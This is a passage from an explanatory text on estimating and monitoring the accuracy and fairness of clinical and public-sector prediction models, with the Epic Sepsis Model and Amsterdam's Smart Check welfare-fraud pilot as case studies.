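Estimated error = average of μ(x) over the new hospital's patients + (1 / n_old) × sum of v(x) × (loss − μ(x)) over the old hospital's tested patients

n_old is the number of patients at the old hospital, tested or not, and μ and v are now estimates. The first term is the predicted error at the new hospital. The second term corrects that prediction using patients with known outcomes. It weights each patient's residual, the actual loss minus the predicted loss, by the number of new patients that person represents. The doubly robust estimator for tax audits has the same structure, but it predicts unpaid tax instead of a model's loss and covers a single population.

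Suppose the loss model correctly predicts 10% for younger patients but predicts 15% for older ones, half the true figure. The first term is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15% = 12.5%. Among the 50 older patients with a test, the loss model predicts 7.5 errors, but there were 15, so the residuals add up to 7.5. Multiplying by the weight of 10 gives 75 errors per 1,000 patients, or 7.5 percentage points. The residuals for younger patients add up to zero. The estimate is 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%.

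A correct loss model also protects the estimate from wrong weights. If the analyst wrongly believes that half of older patients had a test, their weight falls from 10 to 5, and weighting alone gives 12.5%. But if the loss model is right, the residuals add up to zero. Multiplying them by the wrong weight still gives zero, so the estimate stays at 20%.

If both models are wrong, the estimate is 16.25%. The remaining error of 3.75 points is half the loss model's 7.5-point error, because the weight is half what it should be. Since the errors multiply, the method can use flexible machine-learning models whose errors shrink fairly slowly as the sample grows. If each model's error shrinks faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, their product shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, and the usual confidence intervals are valid. The analyst has to fit these models on different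 patients from those used for the correction, because a loss model's residuals are misleadingly small on its own training cases.

### Tests on intensive-care records

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. They trained models at hospital 208, a large non-teaching hospital in the South with a fairly typical mix of patients, and estimated the models' error at three other hospitals. Hospital 443, also in the South, had younger patients and more African American patients. Hospital 199, in the Northeast, had a typical age range and more white patients. Hospital 283, in the Midwest, had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was unknown or "other".

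The first experiment used real patients with simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. The simulated risk rose with age. About 30% of the old hospital's patients had a label, and the researchers gradually made labels scarcer among the oldest.

The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three new hospitals. The method that corrected only for patient mix overestimated the error at each of them, and its bias grew as labelling depended more on age. The method that corrected only for selective testing was roughly unbiased for new patients at hospital 208, but not elsewhere. Weighting for both patient mix and selective testing without a loss model was also clearly biased, though in fully synthetic data it was roughly unbiased but less precise.

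The doubly robust method's advantage was smaller when measured by typical error, which includes random scatter as well as bias. The patient-mix method did about as well at hospital 443, and the selective-testing method did about as well at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. A hospital wouldn't know in advance which simpler method would be good enough, which is a reason to correct for both patient mix and selective testing.

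The comparison is somewhat unfair to the patient-mix method. The researchers adapted it by adding up the residuals of labelled patients and dividing by the number of all patients at the old hospital, so with 30% labelled, it makes only about 30% of the necessary correction, even if labelling is random. The selection of patients for labelling was also mild. Even at the strongest setting, patients in their eighties had about a 25% chance of a label under the published formulas, compared with 31% for people under 80.

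The second experiment used real results from laboratory tests for heart strain (BNP), heart damage (troponin), muscle damage (creatine kinase) and low blood oxygen. A patient had a label only if a doctor ordered the test in the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199, the doubly robust error estimate was well above both the unadjusted estimate and the one corrected only for selective testing. For troponin and creatine kinase, the estimates varied less between hospitals.

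Nobody knows the true error in these cases, so the differences show that the choice of method matters but not which method is right. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because a doctor may order a troponin test for chest pain, which was not among the inputs (demographics, admission details and the type of intensive-care unit). The database contains results for patients tested at the new hospitals, so comparing the predicted and actual error among them would have been a useful partial check.

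### When the assumptions fail

In further simulations, the researchers broke one assumption at a time. When an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as its influence grew. Every method also became more biased when P(Y|X) differed between the hospitals. The two methods that corrected for both problems did best under a changed P(Y|X) and under mild to moderate unrecorded selection, but strong unrecorded selection degraded all the methods.

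In the age example, suppose the model is wrong about 30% of the older patients whom doctors tested and 50% of those they didn't test. Its error among all older patients at the old hospital is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50% = 45%, and its error at the new hospital is 27.5%. The estimator still gives 20%, because its residuals come only from tested patients. Unrecorded selection of this kind also made the ECG models in Boston rank untested patients in the wrong order.

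The estimator performed well when the researchers removed all labels from one extreme of the old hospital's population. In general, though, its error estimate for patients unlike any with labels comes entirely from the loss model's extrapolation.

If the label comes from a blood test, the new hospital could instead run the model without showing anyone the scores and test 200 randomly chosen patients. If the true error were 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and it wouldn't depend on anything the old hospital did. Testing patients at random would be much harder to justify for an invasive procedure such as catheterization.

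### Alarms for a model in use

An estimate made before deployment can go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually implicit, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Hospitals can watch for such changes in the model's inputs and scores, and in patients' outcomes once these are known.

The clinical model's inputs are available immediately. A classifier trained on them to distinguish this month's patients from last year's can detect an influx of older people or a change in a laboratory's units. As with the electricity customers, it can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed or whether the clinical model has become less accurate.

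Scores are just as quick to check, and they change only when the model's inputs change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model as COVID-19 arrived. The model comes with Epic Systems' widely used medical-records software and predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. But the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study didn't measure accuracy, and scores alone can't show whether patients are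 sicker or the model is failing.

Outcomes can reveal a change in P(Y|X), but they take time to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital would also need about 190 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model now catches 50% of them instead of 60%. If outcomes are recorded only for tested patients, this monitoring will miss changes among untested patients, whose outcomes were also missing from the original training data.

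### Treatment that changes the labels

If a model's alert leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment works, the predicted outcome never happens and the alert looks false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model therefore appears worse as it prevents more harm.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Of the other 900 patients, 10 deteriorate. The alerts lead doctors to treat 60 more patients, which prevents deterioration in 30 of the 50.

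| | Without the alerts' effect | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 890 of 900 (98.9%) | 890 of 900 (98.9%) |

The last row doesn't change, provided the model influences doctors only through its alerts. A hospital that trusted the first two rows might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

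Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how many cases the alerts prevented. If doctors treated 4% of patients before the model and 10% after, and treatment lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, the alerts prevented deterioration in 0.5 × 6% = 3% of patients. Dividing this by the 10% of patients who had an alert gives 30 percentage points, and adding that to the recorded 20% gives the true figure of 50%. In simulations where the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded values were off by about 65% in the first row and about 40% in the second, while the corrected values stayed close to the true ones.

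The correction requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect and no unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

A hospital could instead withhold scores for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another approach, in which the model predicts a patient's risk under a specified treatment. Ideally, developers train such models on data from randomized trials.

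### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise and when.

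*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, using a clinical definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

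In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The researchers suspect that some of the inputs revealed doctors' own suspicions, and a model that relies on such inputs can look accurate without giving doctors new information.

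### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition as its label, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In a 2025 evaluation in one emergency department, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

Three studies in 2026 also included hospitalized patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in live use at four health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the model ran silently, so staff never saw the scores. The last column shows how many flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was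 low enough to catch about 60% of cases.

| Study | Hospital visits | Alerts shown | Adjusted to local records | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | No | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients in Wong and colleagues' study. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

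Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. This is true of scores from before a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Weekly checks during the six-month study found no deterioration.

Much of the variation comes from the mix of patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom it is harder to tell who has sepsis, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis. For the same scores, it was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public-health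 surveillance.

A threshold chosen at one hospital may also fail at another. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. In a statement reported by Vaidya, Epic says it advises customers to validate and customize its models locally.

These AUCs also depend on using each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, at each hour of a stay, whether patients with higher scores developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The other two studies also evaluated individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over periods of 4 to 12 hours. Local training may explain part of the difference. Their AUCs were likely also higher because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stay. High scores and sepsis are both most common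 soon after arrival, which raises the AUC when researchers pool predictions from different hours.

### Labels that depend on alerts

In live use, alerts could also make the sepsis model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 label requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, the patient will be recorded as having sepsis and the alert will count as correct. This is the opposite of the bias that Ansari and colleagues describe, and both can occur in the same hospital.

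Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk that alerts affect the labels. They found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, and note that the hospitals were already using alerts from the old one. This is only partly reassuring, because the rate can stay the same while different patients receive the label, and the old alerts may already have affected the earlier rates. The comparison between versions could also favour the new one, since only its alerts reached staff during the study. But the silent studies found similar AUCs, so the effect of alerts on labels probably explains little of the new version's accuracy.

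Running the model silently doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. A patient with sepsis who never had a culture or antibiotics counts as healthy in all three studies, so "60% of cases" means 60% of the cases that doctors treated. Physicians could look for missed cases by reviewing charts, but if doctors missed sepsis in 0.5% of the remaining patients, a random sample of 1,000 of those patients' charts would contain only about five cases. Reviewers could find more by drawing extra charts from patients with signs of organ failure, then weight the results to correct for the extra sampling, as in a stratified tax audit.

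## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: a corrected model in a live pilot

Amsterdam designed a model called Smart Check to choose which applications for social assistance to investigate. Early tests found a bias against migrants, which the city corrected by reweighting the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model showed a bias in the opposite direction, and the city dropped the project.

Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, and payments may be late during an investigation. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too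 much has to repay the excess.

The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

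### Training on past investigations

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The 15 inputs included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

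More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The label was also subjective, as the city admitted, because investigators had to decide whether an unclear application deserved a closer look. If they judged migrants more harshly, the model would learn the same bias.

### Errors in the first version

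The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This comparison needs outcomes only for flagged applications, so it avoids the selective labels problem, though it still relies on investigators' judgement.

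Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch citizens and 60% of the others were investigation-worthy, so they probably come from past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

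By the city's measure, non-Dutch citizens were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

### Reweighting by nationality and outcome

The city gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases with nothing to investigate. In a standard version of this method, a case from group g with label y has the weight

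w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 400 Western and 600 non-Western people are labeled investigation-worthy. The weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 for an investigation-worthy Western case and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 for a non-Western one. After weighting, each group has 500 investigation-worthy cases, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

Importance weighting makes the training data resemble the population the model will score, but this reweighting doesn't. Nationality was not an input, so the weights could change the scores only through inputs related to it. If those inputs are related to nationality differently among new applicants, the correction can be too strong or too weak.

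In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

The difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the table, also grew. When groups differ in their true rates, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure in the table, but it can equalise the city's measure and the share of flags that are wrong. For example, it could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of the people flagged in each. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed if true rates differ.

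### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The pilot lasted from April to August 2023 according to the city's project history, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted version in tests | Live pilot |
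|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick applications that deserved one. According to the city's project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

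The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so there was no concurrent screening to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison with earlier caseworker screening also reflects changes in who applied.

### Why the correction did not hold

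How past cases were selected can explain the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications are investigation-worthy, and that investigation-worthy applications and the rest each look the same as they did in the training data. An application scoring 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy, and the city would need a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a chance above 56%. The 7% is a rough guide because it is the share caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that warranted investigation.

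A change in the share of cases worth investigating doesn't explain the reversal by citizenship so easily. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, in data where 53% of Dutch citizens and 40% of others had nothing to investigate. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would then have flagged 28% of Dutch citizens and 37.5% of others. If those two rates stayed the same but 90% of each group had nothing to investigate, the model would wrongly flag about 25% of all Dutch citizens and 34% of all others, whereas in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often.

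The city never tried to correct the gap between men and women in wrongful flags. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in tests, but women more often in the pilot. The weights alone can't explain the reversal, because the city had applied them before those tests.

Investigators may have judged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently. Suppose the model flags 100 applicants from each group, and 60 in each have nothing to investigate. If investigators wrongly uphold 10 of those 60 flags for Dutch applicants and 25 for non-Dutch applicants, the records show 50 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and 35 wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants. Harsher treatment of non-Dutch applicants would therefore look like bias against Dutch applicants. This could also explain the caseworkers' pattern. But investigators found the opposite pattern when they checked the first version, so either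 their judgement would have to have changed or another cause would have to have contributed.

The gap between men and women could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the underlying rates were equal. If it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in 200. The reporters also compared eight overlapping groupings, which makes it more likely that at least one gap was due to chance.

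The people applying in 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants, and the published results can't separate this from a change in investigators' judgement. The city could check for a change in applicants by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, as researchers did with inspected and uninspected electricity customers. To check for a change in judgement, it could ask investigators to assess a mixture of old and new files without seeing the dates, nationalities or model scores.

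### Whether the city should have stopped

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed age and some other inputs. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the model from the start.

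Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. He also questioned whether a city should use past behaviour to judge what residents will do, and suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied.

A study completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 had already found that fairness corrections don't always work as promised. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports that, according to the study, much depends on the quality of the original data.

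In November 2023, the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city couldn't be sure the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Those decisions are worth studying too, but the pilot gave little reason to prefer the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

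### Fuller records for people who use public services

Smart Check's inputs included previous benefits, which the city can record only for people who have applied for them. Public agencies often know much more about people who use their services than about people who don't. An American county, for example, may have records of mental-health treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but not of treatment paid for by private insurers. Its file would then show zero treatments for a parent treated privately, as it would for a parent who never had any.

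This is differential feature under-reporting. The records are missing information in the model's inputs, whereas in the health-cost example the label could miss illness. Missing inputs can distort a model's predictions even if every label is correct.

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, represent the recorded input X as

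X = Z × ξ

Z is the true value, and ξ is 1 if the agency records it and 0 if not. The probability that the agency records a value, m, differs between groups. A true zero and a missing value look the same in the file.

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and half of each group has a history of treatment. The true risk of a bad outcome is 25% for people with this history and 5% for those without it. The file shows every history in A but only half of those in B.

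| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| History on file | 500 | 250 |
| No history on file | 500 | 750 |
| True average risk | 15% | 15% |
| Average risk predicted from the file | 17% | 13% |

Of the 1,250 people with no history on file, 250 actually have one, so the average risk across all 1,250 is 9%. A model that can't distinguish the groups gives everyone this score, which overestimates the risk in A and underestimates it in B. A programme that selects everyone with a score above 20% selects half of A and a quarter of B.

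With several inputs, the model puts less weight on the incomplete one and more on others correlated with it. Akpinar and colleagues prove that, at high cutoffs, the group with more missing information can be selected too rarely or too often, depending on how the inputs are related. In their experiments with census and criminal-justice data, that group was usually selected too rarely.

They also used a US county's records to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. When they deleted the behavioural-health records of families without Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The real effect could be larger, because the original records were probably incomplete. Removing the behavioural-health inputs altogether reversed the disparity for Medicaid families, but led the model to select more Black families when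 the programme was small.

Other common fixes also failed. Filling in every zero with a plausible value replaced many true zeros. In the criminal-justice test, training only on people with a non-zero record recovered the correct relation between inputs and risk, but worsened the disparity because the model still had to score people with missing records.

The researchers' own remedy has two parts. In training, they replace the usual loss with

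(1/m) × loss using the recorded value − ((1 − m)/m) × loss using zero

If m is 0.5 and the loss would be 2 with the true value and 6 with zero, this gives −2 when the value is on file and 6 when it is missing. The average is 2, the loss with the true value. For prediction, they replace each zero with the average true value among people in the same group who have a zero on file. In the example, a third of the people in B with no history on file actually have one, so their score becomes 11.7%, while the score for people in A with no history on file falls to 5%. Both groups now have the correct average of 15%, but a cutoff of 20% still selects twice as many people from A, because the records don't show which people in B have a hidden history.

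With more inputs, the remedy considerably reduced disparities in the criminal-justice data without a visible loss of accuracy. But the researchers had created the missing values by deleting data and had generated the outcomes from a linear formula, and they didn't test the remedy on the county's records. The remedy also requires an estimate of m for each group, and their method can estimate m only if values are missing at random within the group. A county would need to know which families belong to which group, and its files often don't show who has private insurance.
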